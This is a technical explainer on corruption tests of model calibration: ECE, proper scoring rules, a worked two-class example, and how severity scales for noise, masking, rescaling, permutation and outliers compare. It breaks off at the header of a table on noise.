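# Testing predictive uncertainty with corrupted input features: noise, masking, scaling, permutation and outliers at graded severity

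## Confidence, calibration and the test of an unchanged model

A corruption test of predictive uncertainty measures how a trained machine-learning model responds to damaged inputs. The experimenter leaves the model unchanged, damages the numerical inputs in a test set by known, increasing amounts, and keeps the correct answers. Most classifiers (models that assign an input to one of several classes) output a probability for every class, and the probability given to the predicted class is the model's *confidence*. Accuracy usually falls as the inputs get worse, but it is less obvious whether confidence also falls. This matters because a user who cannot check the answers has only the model's confidence to judge them by.

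This is a practical concern with chemical sensors. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012) holds 13,910 measurements from 16 sensors, which a laboratory at the University of California San Diego exposed to six gases over 36 months. *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles*, the paper that introduced the data, reports that the laboratory used the same sensor array throughout, under tightly controlled conditions. The sensors still drifted, which *Assessing Machine Learning Approaches to Address IoT Sensor Drift* (2021) defines as a change over time in a sensor's response or raw measurements. The task is easy within a short stretch of time. The repository divides the recordings into ten chronological batches and lists accuracies between 98.9% and 100% for the first nine when training and test rows come from the same batch.

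Across batches the task is much harder. Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, trained a small neural network on the first two batches, chose its settings on the next three, and then ran it unchanged on the last five. With toluene left out, because several middle batches lack it, there were five gases to tell apart. Accuracy averaged over the gases was 0.576, well above the 0.2 of a blind guess. The log loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class, was 2.151. A model that gave every gas a probability of 0.2 would have scored ln 5 = 1.609, and lower is better. So the network named the right gas more often than not, and its probabilities were still worse than an admission of total ignorance. For both figures to hold, its mistakes must have left the true gas with a typical probability below 6%.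 (Gas concentrations also varied between batches, so sensor ageing may not account for all of this.)

Jourdan, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments*, trained seven kinds of classifier on half of the first ten months of the same recordings. On the other half, all seven had confidence close to their accuracy. On months 11 to 36, accuracy fell sharply for all seven, but confidence fell visibly for only some, most of all for the random forest (a model that averages many decision trees). Labels for checking the answers typically exist only for an initial calibration period, as *Assessing Machine Learning Approaches to Address IoT Sensor Drift* assumes for its experiments. After that, an operator sees only the confidence, and so might not have noticed that the other models had become less accurate.

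### Shift and calibration

X denotes the input features and Y the label. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the joint distribution of X and Y in training and in use. The joint distribution factors into P(X), how often each input occurs, and P(Y | X), how probable each label is for a given input. In a *covariate shift*, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. For example, a clinic may start to see older patients while the risk at any given age stays the same. From here on, a *corruption* means a defined change to the input features of test data that leaves the labels unchanged. Some authors call every such corruption a covariate shift, although Landers points out that altering the features while keeping the labels generally changes P(Y | X) too.

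*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For confidence, the usual definition, which Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, sets out with worked examples, requires that

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c,$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class. Of all the predictions made with confidence 0.7, seven in ten should be right.

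The crudest check is the *confidence gap*, mean confidence minus accuracy, which is positive when a model is overconfident on average. It can be zero by accident if overconfidence in one place offsets underconfidence in another. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) removes some of that cancellation. It sorts N predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and averages the absolute gaps:

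$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

For each bin, acc is the share of correct predictions, conf is the mean confidence, and $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions. Pavlovic's example has nine predictions and bins of width 0.2. The correct predictions have confidences 0.58, 0.64, 0.70, 0.78, 0.83 and 0.85; the wrong ones have 0.51, 0.63 and 0.92.

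| Bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Absolute gap | Weighted by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.067 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.104. The confidence gap for the same predictions is only 0.716 − 0.667 = 0.049, because the middle bin is underconfident and offsets part of the overconfidence elsewhere.

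Some known defects of ECE matter for a corruption test. Its value depends on the bins. Sorting the same nine predictions into ten bins (each including its upper edge) raises the ECE from 0.104 to 0.176. Errors of opposite sign inside one bin can still cancel, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes. The estimate is also biased upwards for well-calibrated models. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) describes a simulation of a perfectly calibrated model, with confidences patterned on those of a real image classifier. Measured with 15 equal-width bins, the model appeared to have a large calibration error. *V-ECE* (2026) explains that chance fluctuations in each bin's accuracy enter as absolute values, so they add up instead of averaging out. A small ECE on a modest test set is therefore weak evidence for or against good calibration. A change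 in ECE between clean and corrupted copies of the same rows, measured with the same bins, can be informative if it is large compared with this noise.

### Scores that reward the true probabilities

A *proper scoring rule* is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probabilities. Two are standard. With $p_{i,k}$ for the probability that the model gives to class k on row i, $y_i$ for the true class and K for the number of classes,

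$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p_{i,k} - \mathbf{1}[y_i = k]\bigr)^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_{i,y_i}.$$

Lower is better for both. Some papers omit the division by K, so two-class Brier scores from different papers can differ by a factor of two.

The two-class case shows why the Brier score is proper. If the true probability of the first class is q and the model states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only at p = q. Expected log loss is also lowest at p = q, but log loss penalizes extreme mistakes much more heavily. It is 4.6 when the model gives the true class a probability of 0.01 and 6.9 when it gives 0.001, and it has no upper bound, whereas the two-class Brier score of a single prediction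 never exceeds 1. A few confident errors can therefore dominate the log loss of a whole test set. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, list this emphasis on the tails as the drawback of log loss.

Regression models predict a number, so accuracy and confidence need substitutes. If the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each row, it implies an interval for every confidence level α. The 90% interval under a normal distribution is μ ± 1.645σ, for example. Calibration then means correct *coverage*: 90% of the true values should fall inside the 90% intervals, half of them inside the 50% intervals, and so on. van der Lende, Ferrao and Müller-Hof (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes*, average the discrepancy over B equally spaced levels:

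$$\text{calibration error} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B}\bigl|\alpha_k - \text{coverage}(\alpha_k)\bigr|.$$

If only 80% of the true values fall inside the 90% intervals, that level contributes 0.10 to the sum. The intervals are then too narrow, which is the regression counterpart of overconfidence.

### A two-class example

An example simple enough to solve exactly helps to distinguish these quantities, and the same example is used for every corruption that follows. It has two equally likely classes, +1 and −1, and a single feature x. The feature is normally distributed within each class, with mean +0.8 in class +1, mean −0.8 in class −1, and variance 0.36 in both. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 0.36 + 0.8² = 1. The feature is therefore already *standardised*, meaning that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as it would after subtracting the training mean and dividing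 by the training standard deviation.

Because the classes are equally likely, the log-odds of +1 against −1 equal the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at x:

$$\ln\frac{P(+1 \mid x)}{P(-1 \mid x)} = \frac{(x+0.8)^2 - (x-0.8)^2}{2 \times 0.36} = \frac{3.2x}{0.72} = 4.444x.$$

The probability of +1 is $1/(1+e^{-4.444x})$, which is 0.71 at x = 0.2 and 0.97 at x = 0.8. We assume a model that has learned this rule exactly, so any later problems come from the corruption and not from poor training.

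The model predicts +1 when x is positive. A row from class +1 has positive x with probability Φ(0.8/0.6) = Φ(1.333) = 0.909, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. By symmetry, a row from class −1 has negative x with the same probability, so accuracy is 0.909. The stated probabilities are the true ones, so predictions with confidence c are right with frequency c. Averaging over all c makes mean confidence equal to accuracy, so the confidence gap is zero. Numerical integration gives a Brier score of 0.067 and a log loss of 0.221.

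### Calibrated and uninformative

A second predictor for the same problem never looks at x and gives each class a probability of 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated, because half the rows belong to each class, but it is useless. This can also happen with unequal classes. Pavlovic describes a set of ten images, seven of them cats, on which a model that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of zero. Ovadia and colleagues note that, in general, returning the overall class frequencies for every input optimises ECE.

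A less obvious version keeps the good predictions and discards only the information in the confidence. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) took a pretrained image classifier with 85.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and replaced every confidence with the accuracy estimated on held-out images. ECE dropped to 0.18%, compared with 2.59% for temperature scaling, a standard repair that divides the model's raw scores by a fitted number. Judged by accuracy and ECE, which is all many papers report, the constant confidence was better. But its log loss was 1.45, against 0.57 for temperature scaling, and its Brier score was also worse. Chidambaram and Ge recommend reporting a proper scoring rule next to any calibration metric.

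The two-class example reproduces the whole pattern in exact form. The table's last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as one half.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | Log loss | Correct ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct log-odds, 4.444x | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.221 | 0.87 |
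| Same predicted classes, confidence fixed at 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.305 | 0.50 |
| Probability 0.5 for each class, always | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.50 |

Ovadia and colleagues quote a decomposition that explains the Brier column, in which the score equals uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Uncertainty depends only on the class frequencies and is 0.25 here. Resolution measures how far individual predictions depart from those frequencies in line with the outcomes, and reliability, despite its name, is the calibration error. All three predictors have a reliability term of zero. Resolution is 0.183 for the correct model and zero for the constant prediction of 0.5.

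A predictor that does not use the features gives the same output however corrupted they are, so its ECE stays at zero at every severity. Likewise, a regression model that outputs the overall distribution of the target for every row has correct coverage under any corruption. A flat calibration curve is therefore a good sign only if the model uses its inputs, and a reader needs accuracy or a proper score beside the curve to check whether it does.

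### Error ranking and novelty detection

People who want "good uncertainty" from a model may want *error ranking* rather than calibration. Error ranking requires wrong answers to have lower confidence than right ones, whatever the exact values, and the last column of the table measures it. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that ranking and calibration are independent requirements, and the example supports this. Fixing the confidence at 0.909 keeps the calibration but destroys the ranking. Doubling every log-odds keeps the ranking but ruins the calibration, because nearly all the confidences become too high.

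Whether ranking or calibration matters depends on the use. A factory that sends the least certain fifth of its cases to a human inspector needs only ranking, because it can find the cut-off on validation data. A rule such as "act if the risk exceeds 0.8" needs calibration, and so does estimating a model's accuracy from its mean confidence when labels are missing, as they were for the gas-sensor operator. Shift can still be a problem when only ranking is needed. Jaeger and colleagues set cut-offs on clean images to keep the error rate among accepted cases below a target, and the guarantee started to fail under image corruptions.

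*Novelty detection* is a different task again, that of recognising when an input is unlike the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to the common practice of using a classifier's uncertainty for this purpose. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may label an airplane with high confidence if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs. It can also be uncertain about an ordinary input that is ambiguous. Methods that use a network's internal features instead of its probabilities have a related weakness. In one experiment, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks had learned little that separates cats from dogs, so a feature-distance detector scored only 0.537 at identifying dogs as unfamiliar, where 0.5 is chance.

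In the two-class example, the model's confidence at x = 0 is 0.5, the lowest possible, although values near zero occur regularly in clean data. At x = 5 the log-odds are 22.2, and the model gives the other class a probability of about two in ten billion. Yet 5 is seven standard deviations from the nearer class mean and almost never occurs in clean data. Confidence here measures distance from the boundary between the classes, so it rises as an input moves further beyond the training data.

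Novelty detection and error ranking conflict when the model still classifies a lightly corrupted row correctly, because a good novelty detector flags the row and a good error ranking does not. Jaeger and colleagues favor error ranking wherever the stated purpose is to catch a classifier's failures, because the definition of an outlier is subjective, whereas a wrong prediction can be identified objectively. The corruption test primarily measures calibration, and sometimes error ranking. It does not test novelty detection, although a drop in mean confidence may alert someone to a fault.

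### The steps of the test

Ovadia and colleagues ran the best-known version of the test on neural networks, mostly with distorted images. van der Lende and colleagues adapted it to tables of numerical features, and their procedure comes down to this:

1. Standardise each feature, then tune and train the model on clean training rows.
2. Freeze the model. Nothing in it changes from here on.
3. Measure accuracy and calibration on the clean test rows.
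4. Apply one corruption (added noise, masking, rescaling, permutation or outliers) to the test features at a chosen *severity* s, a number that sets how strong the corruption is, and leave the labels as they were.
5. Run the frozen model on the corrupted rows and take the same measurements.
6. Raise s and repeat, with several independently trained models so that luck in training does not decide the result.

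The training mean and standard deviation are part of the *frozen model*, like its weights. Recomputing them on the corrupted rows would be a mild form of refitting and would cancel some corruptions.

Van der Lende and colleagues used severities of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on two datasets. One asks for a number describing protein structure from nine features; the other asks whether a second of brain recording, given as 178 values, shows an epileptic seizure. Five training runs and five corruptions gave them 25 values of each metric at every severity. They report ECE with accuracy for classification, and coverage error with mean absolute error for regression, but no proper score under corruption. (Their printed formula for ECE divides by the number of bins where it should divide by the number of predictions, presumably a slip in the write-up.)

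Ideally, as Ovadia and colleagues describe it, a model's uncertainty rises to match its falling accuracy as the shift grows, and calibration stays about where it was on clean data. In terms of the confidence gap, the curves of mean confidence and accuracy against s should coincide. In the two-class example both curves start at 0.909, and the frozen model multiplies every input value by 4.444 at all levels of s. Its accuracy depends only on whether the value still has the right sign, and its confidence only on how far the value is from zero, so a corruption can change either one without a matching change in the other.

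## The five corruptions and what severity means

The gap between confidence and accuracy depends on the type and strength of the corruption. Van der Lende and colleagues use five corruptions and set the strength of each with the same number, s. In the table, $x_{ij}$ is the standardised value of feature j in row i, and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of feature j, which is 1 after standardisation.

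| Corruption | Value after corruption | What s controls |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | $x_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$, where $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma s$ | Size of the noise |
| Masking | 0 with probability s, otherwise $x_{ij}$ | Share of values erased |
| Rescaling | $(1+s)\,x_{ij}$ | Size of the stretch |
| Permutation | $x_{\pi(i)j}$, the same feature from a random row π(i), with probability s, otherwise $x_{ij}$ | Share of values replaced |
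| Outliers | $x_{ij} + 3\sigma_j$ or $x_{ij} - 3\sigma_j$ with probability s, otherwise $x_{ij}$ | Share of values hit |

Anyone repeating the test first has to decide what σ means in the noise formula, because the paper does not define it. The arithmetic below takes it to be 1, the standard deviation of a standardised feature. They also have to decide how to choose donors, because the donor row π(i) has no column index. Read literally, the formula takes all the replaced values in a row from one donor, so at s = 0.8 about four-fifths of the row would be a copy of another row, with most relations between features intact. Drawing a new donor for each feature would break those relations, which is the stated purpose of the corruption.

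The test sets held 9,146 protein structures and 2,300 brain recordings, a fifth of the data. For each kind of model and each severity, van der Lende and colleagues pooled a metric's 25 values (five training runs times five corruptions) into one box plot.

At s = 0 the formulas change nothing, so the 25 pooled values are just five numbers, one per training run, each repeated five times. At higher severities the box mixes random variation between training runs with differences between corruptions. If the corruptions differ more than the training runs do, the 25 values fall into five groups of five, and the median lies in the third group. The two most harmful corruptions could then do any amount of damage without changing the median. This would matter less if every corruption did roughly the same damage at a given s.

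### Severity levels in image benchmarks

Graded corruption came to tabular data from image recognition, though speech researchers already had noisy test recordings by 2000. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) standardized the method in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 corruptions (kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion) at five levels each to the ImageNet validation photographs, and released the 75 altered versions of the set as ImageNet-C. The benchmark's rules let researchers test existing networks on these images but discourage training on them.

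Levels 1 to 5 rank severity only within a single corruption. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. To correct for this, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's error rates over the five levels of each corruption and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. The newer ResNet-50 had 57% of AlexNet's errors under brightness changes and 89% under glass blur, with an average of 76.7% over all 15 corruptions.

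ResNet-50 also made far fewer errors on clean images, 23.9% against 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error rate before dividing, the average ratio rose to 105%. So ResNet-50 was more accurate on corrupted images but lost slightly more accuracy to the corruption. Comparing calibration curves involves a similar choice between ECE itself and its change from clean data, because models rarely start with the same ECE.

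Later image benchmarks chose their severity levels by looking at the effect of the corruption. *MNIST-C* (2019), a set of corrupted handwritten digits, started from 31 candidate corruptions and used severities that lowered model performance but kept the content recognisable. *SwordBench* (2026) measured the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, on ImageNet-C. Gaussian noise noticeably reduced accuracy from level 3, but shot noise (the graininess of dim photographs) did so only from level 4. The benchmark leaves out level 5 because the damage often obscures the object, and it is then unfair to expect the original label. Nobody can tell by eye whether a row of nine protein measurements is still recognisable, so severity for tabular data needs a numerical measure.

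### How far each corruption moves a value

A simple yardstick is the mean squared displacement, the average of $(x' - x)^2$ over all values, where x′ is the corrupted value. For a standardised feature, the average of x² is 1, and the five results follow directly:

- Added noise moves a value by ε, whose mean square is s² when σ = 1.
- Masking moves a value from x to 0 with probability s, which gives s × 1 = s.
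- Rescaling moves a value by sx, which gives s².
- Permutation swaps in an independent value with probability s. The difference between two independent values has variance 1 + 1 = 2, which gives 2s.
- Outliers move a value by 3 with probability s, which gives 9s.

| Severity s | Noise | Rescaling | Masking | Permutation | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
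| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 7.2 |

The mildest outliers in the test (0.9) move the data further than the strongest noise (0.64), masking or rescaling. At s = 0.1, outliers move the data 90 times as far as noise does. The noise values are also uncertain because σ is unknown. If σ were 0.5, every entry in the noise column would be a quarter as large.

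Displacement also grows with s at different rates. Doubling s doubles the displacement where s is a probability and quadruples it where s is a size. If a model's accuracy fell in proportion to displacement, its plot against s would be a straight line under masking, but under noise it would be nearly flat at first and then drop increasingly steeply. A reader might conclude that the model tolerates mild noise well, when the curve's shape comes entirely from how the formula uses s.

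In the table, masking has the middle displacement at every severity, because s² < s < 2s < 9s for any s between 0 and 1. If harm followed displacement, the median of the 25 values in a pooled box plot would always come from masking, and outlier corruption would appear only at the edge of the plot. Harm does not follow displacement exactly, since it also depends on which way a value moves relative to the boundary between the classes. But there is no reason to expect the errors from using displacement to measure harm to cancel out and make equal values of s comparable.

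### The number of features

Masking, permutation and outliers leave some values alone, so some rows may escape completely. If each value has an independent chance s of corruption, a row with d features escapes with probability

$$(1-s)^d.$$

At s = 0.1, the probability that a row with nine protein features has no corrupted values is 0.9⁹ = 0.39. Another 39% of rows have exactly one corrupted value, and 23% have two or more. For a brain recording with 178 readings, the probability of having no corrupted values is about seven in a billion. Practically every recording has some, typically about 18, give or take 4. Leaving 39% of the recordings untouched would require s near 0.005, about a nineteenth of the lowest non-zero severity in the study.

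So the same s produces different kinds of test set depending on the number of features. With nine features, some rows are damaged and others stay clean, and any average over rows combines the model's behaviour on both. Overconfidence on the damaged rows can look mild because clean rows share the same confidence bins. With 178 features, every row has similar damage, so the average describes a typical row. The experimenter knows which values the program changed, and could report the damaged rows separately so that clean rows don't affect their results.

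By s = 0.4, only 1% of the protein rows remain undamaged, so a curve over s reflects both the growing number of damaged rows and the worsening damage within each row. Noise and rescaling do not have this problem because they change almost every value at any s above zero.

The calculation also assumes that corruption affects individual values. A dead sensor erases a whole column, which affects every row. The paper describes outliers as affecting "a fraction s of the features", which could mean individual values or whole columns. With nine features and s = 0.1, corrupting whole columns would mean corrupting 0.9 of a column, so that version would need a different grid of severities.

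### Fixed grids and single-number summaries

Other tabular studies set severity to suit other purposes. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) tests programs that find errors in tables. It corrupts 10%, 20% or 30% of the cells with typing errors, missing values, swapped cells or noise. This equalises the number of errors, which is right for testing an error detector, but not how much they mislead a classifier. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) follows the image convention, with levels 1, 3 and 5 for mild, moderate and severe. Its tabular corruptions include missing values, noise, scaling errors, inconsistent units and swapped values. As with images, the levels rank severity within each corruption but are not comparable across corruptions.

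*Sparse-by-Design Cross-Modality Prediction* (Cenacchi, 2026) uses a grid of corruptions fixed in advance and averages the results over all conditions and training runs into one robustness score. The grid has noise of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 feature standard deviations, masking of 10%, 30% and 50% of the features, rounding to 8, 6 and 4 bits, and removal of contiguous blocks covering 10%, 20% and 30%. On standardised features, the noise levels give displacements of 0.0025, 0.01 and 0.04, and the masking levels give 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The strongest noise therefore gives less than half the displacement of the weakest masking. Rounding to 4 bits over a range of six standard deviations gives only about 0.01. The score probably reflects tolerance of missing values far more than tolerance of noise, although all four types of corruption count equally in the average.

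Wang and Li (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate*, describe a test suite for models that detect rare events in tabular data. The suite adds noise in proportion to each column's standard deviation in the training data, which makes the noise comparable across columns with different units. It also removes values at a set rate per feature, multiplies selected numerical columns by a drift factor, and swaps categories or replaces them with unknown ones. Wang and Li summarise each performance curve by the area under the degradation curve or by the worst loss within a fixed range.

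Both summaries can miss differences that matter to a user. Suppose one model's accuracy falls steadily from 0.90 to 0.70 across the range, while another's stays at 0.90 until the middle and then drops straight to 0.70. Both models have an average loss of 0.10 and a worst loss of 0.20, but a quarter of the way along the range, the first has lost 0.05 and the second has lost nothing. The area also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. Replacing s with s² would stretch one part of the curve and squeeze another, and could reverse the ranking of two models whose curves cross.

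### Signal-to-noise ratios and a test for falling performance

Noise has a natural scale of its own. The *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR) compares the variance of a feature with the variance of the noise added to it, usually in decibels (dB). For a feature with variance $\sigma_j^2$, the noise has variance

$$\alpha\,\sigma_j^2, \qquad \alpha = 10^{-\text{SNR}/10}.$$

The noise variance is 1% of the feature's variance at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 20 dB, 10% at 10 dB, and 100% at 0 dB. With σ = 1, the noise formula of van der Lende and colleagues gives SNRs from 20 dB at s = 0.1 to 1.9 dB at s = 0.8. Reporting the SNR would make noise tests comparable across datasets and papers, but it would not make them comparable with masking or permutation tests.

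Noise at the same SNR can have different correlations between features. *Noise-Response Calibration* (Khomiakov and Frellsen, 2026) compares *uncorrelated* noise, drawn separately for each feature, with *correlated* noise, which has the same correlations as the clean training data. If two standardised features have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them has variance 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. Uncorrelated noise adds 2α to this variance, while correlated noise adds only 0.2α. A model that relies on the difference therefore faces ten times as much noise variance when the noise is uncorrelated, even though each feature has the same SNR in both cases. Uncorrelated noise would suit independent faults in separate sensors, and correlated noise would suit a disturbance that affects related sensors together.

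Khomiakov and Frellsen applied both kinds to large language models used as judges, which label or grade data in place of people. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini 20 labelled examples and had it predict the labels of new rows, with at most ten features per row. They ran five repetitions at each noise level, then fitted a straight line to performance against noise in decibels and used a one-sided test at the 5% level to check whether the slope was below zero. A task counts as *sensitive* if performance on it fell significantly.

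| Task type | Tasks | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular classification | 138 | 49 (36%) |
| Tabular regression | 21 | 5 (24%) |
| Text classification, with misspelt, dropped or inserted text | 4 | 4 (100%) |

Among the sensitive classification tasks, 32 responded to both kinds of noise, 11 only to correlated noise and 6 only to uncorrelated noise. The 17 that responded to only one kind deserve some caution, because two independent tests at the 5% level would have flagged about 13 of the 138 tasks even if none were sensitive. Some of the published labels are also inconsistent with the published p-values. For example, the superconductivity task is labelled sensitive to both kinds of noise, but its p-values are about 0.20. The contrast between text and tables is too large for such errors to explain, but the exact percentages are less certain.

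Khomiakov and Frellsen treat a flat line as a warning that the judge may be relying on shortcuts or memorised associations instead of the features, whereas most robustness studies treat it as a good sign. Their reading is reasonable in principle, since a predictor that ignores its inputs produces a perfectly flat line, but their evidence that it applies here is weak. On clean test data, median accuracy was 0.618 for insensitive tasks and 0.691 for sensitive ones, and the 95% interval for the difference (−0.036 to 0.186) includes zero.

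A line can also be flat because the features are redundant, the noise was too weak, or accuracy was already near chance. Only 1 of the 17 classification datasets with more than 50 features was sensitive, compared with 23 of the 48 with ten or fewer. Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest their limit of ten features per row may have contributed. They also acknowledge that a straight line can miss a sudden collapse at one noise level. The study tracks accuracy and R² (the share of variance explained in regression), not confidence. The same trend test would show whether overconfidence grows with severity by more than chance if it were run on the confidence gap to detect a positive slope instead of a negative one.

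### Matching severities by accuracy lost

Another option is to choose each severity by its effect, so that every corruption costs the same amount of accuracy. In the two-class example the matching severities have exact solutions. With noise of standard deviation s, the spread within each class grows from 0.6 to √(0.36 + s²), so accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{0.36+s^2}}\right).$$

For masking, permutation and outliers, the corrupted rows are right half the time. A masked value sits exactly on the boundary, a permuted value is equally likely to come from either class, and an outlier's random sign almost always overrides the original one. Accuracy is therefore 0.909 − 0.409s for all three. A fall of five percentage points, from 0.909 to 0.859, takes these severities:

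| Corruption | Severity s | Mean squared displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Masking | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Permutation | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Outliers | 0.12 | 1.10 |
| Rescaling | none | – |

Outliers have to move the data nine times as far as masking does to reduce accuracy by the same amount. Rescaling has no entry because multiplying x by a positive number never changes its sign, so accuracy stays at 0.909 at any severity.

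Matching severities by accuracy suits the study of calibration well because, once every corruption lowers accuracy by the same amount, any remaining difference in the confidence gap comes from confidence. The method needs labels and a model on which to measure the accuracy loss, and it cannot handle a corruption that damages confidence alone, as rescaling does here. If the experimenter matches severities separately for each model, a fragile model gets milder corruption than a robust one, and their accuracies are no longer comparable. Matching on one reference model gives every model the same data, but the accuracy losses are then equal only for the reference. Hendrycks and Dietterich accept a similar dependence on a reference model when they divide by AlexNet's errors.

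No single severity schedule suits every purpose. Severity can be measured by displacement or SNR, which describe the change to the data independently of any model, or by accuracy lost, which describes the effect on a particular model. A study can report both kinds of measure for each corruption with little extra work, so readers can redraw the curves against whichever axis suits their question.

### Random draws and training runs

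A point on a corruption curve varies with the random corruption and with the random initialization of training. The corruption usually adds less variation. When it is applied to values independently, its effects average out over the rows of a large test set. For 2,300 rows, the standard error in accuracy from one random draw of the corruption is at most √(0.25/2300) = 0.010, so one draw estimates accuracy to within about 0.02 (two standard errors), and ten draws to within 0.007. For 200 rows, one draw leaves an uncertainty of up to 0.07, so repeating the draw is worth the little extra compute it takes.

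Whole-column corruption is different because one random choice applies to every row. If a program erases one protein feature at random, the result depends on which feature it picks, and adding more rows doesn't average out that effect. With only nine features, the experimenter can instead erase each one in turn.

Training runs take a lot of compute, and most studies stop at five. If ECE varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, the usual 95% interval for the mean is ±0.025 with five runs, ±0.014 with ten and ±0.009 with twenty. Five runs can establish a large difference between two kinds of model but will often miss a small one. Pooling over corruptions does not help. The 25 values that van der Lende and colleagues report come from five trained models, and a model that happens to train badly may give poor results under all five corruptions.

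Every model should be tested on the same corrupted rows, because sharing the random draws makes comparisons more precise without extra work. This happens automatically with a published set such as ImageNet-C. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), a report on a model pretrained on many tables, applies the same principle to artificially generated data by varying only the noise condition and holding the rest of the generating process fixed.

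The program can also reuse the same random draws at every severity. For noise, it draws one standard normal number per value and multiplies it by s. For masking, it draws one uniform number between 0 and 1 per value and erases the value when that number is below s, so the values erased at s = 0.2 include all those erased at s = 0.1. Reusing the draws reduces the random variation between neighbouring points on the curve.

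## Random noise and outliers

Noise and outliers both add a random error to a feature's true value. Noise affects every value, usually by a small amount, as an imprecise instrument does. Outliers are large errors in a minority of the values, such as a spike from a loose connection or a misplaced decimal point. Statisticians have long studied noise as measurement error and outliers as contamination, mostly for their effects on a model fitted to bad data. The effects are different in a corruption test, because the model is fitted to good data and the errors are added afterwards.

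### The classical measurement-error model

In the classical model an instrument returns

$$W = X + \varepsilon,$$

where X is the true value and the error ε has mean zero and constant variance. Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, spell out the other assumptions: errors in repeated readings are uncorrelated, and ε is independent of both the true value and the outcome. Averaging enough readings would therefore recover X. The added-noise corruption follows this model exactly, with the clean standardised feature as X and an error of standard deviation s.

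The *reliability ratio* is the share of the variance in the readings that comes from true differences:

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

The reliability ratio λ is the share of the variance in the noisy readings that comes from the true feature. For a standardised feature with added noise of standard deviation s, λ is 0.96 at s = 0.2 and 0.61 at s = 0.8. McCoy, Wooten and Peterson (2026) explain in *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data* that the estimated slope in a one-predictor linear regression on the noisy readings tends to λ times the true slope. They add that modern statistical learning typically disregards measurement error in the inputs.

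Noise in measured salt intake flattens the fitted slope of blood pressure against salt. An epidemiologist who wants the true effect of salt regards this as a bias, but the flatter slope is the right one for predicting blood pressure from noisy readings, because high readings tend to be partly error. A frozen model keeps the steeper slope it learned from clean data, so it gives noisy readings too much weight.

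### Noise in the two-class example

Noise leaves the class means where they were and raises the variance within each class to 0.36 + s², so the correct log-odds of class +1 become

$$\frac{1.6}{0.36+s^2}\,x.$$

At s = 0.8 the variance is 1 and the correct slope is 1.6, but the frozen model still uses 4.444. At x = 0.5 it therefore gives class +1 a probability of 0.90, when the correct probability is 0.69.

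| Severity s | Correct slope | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
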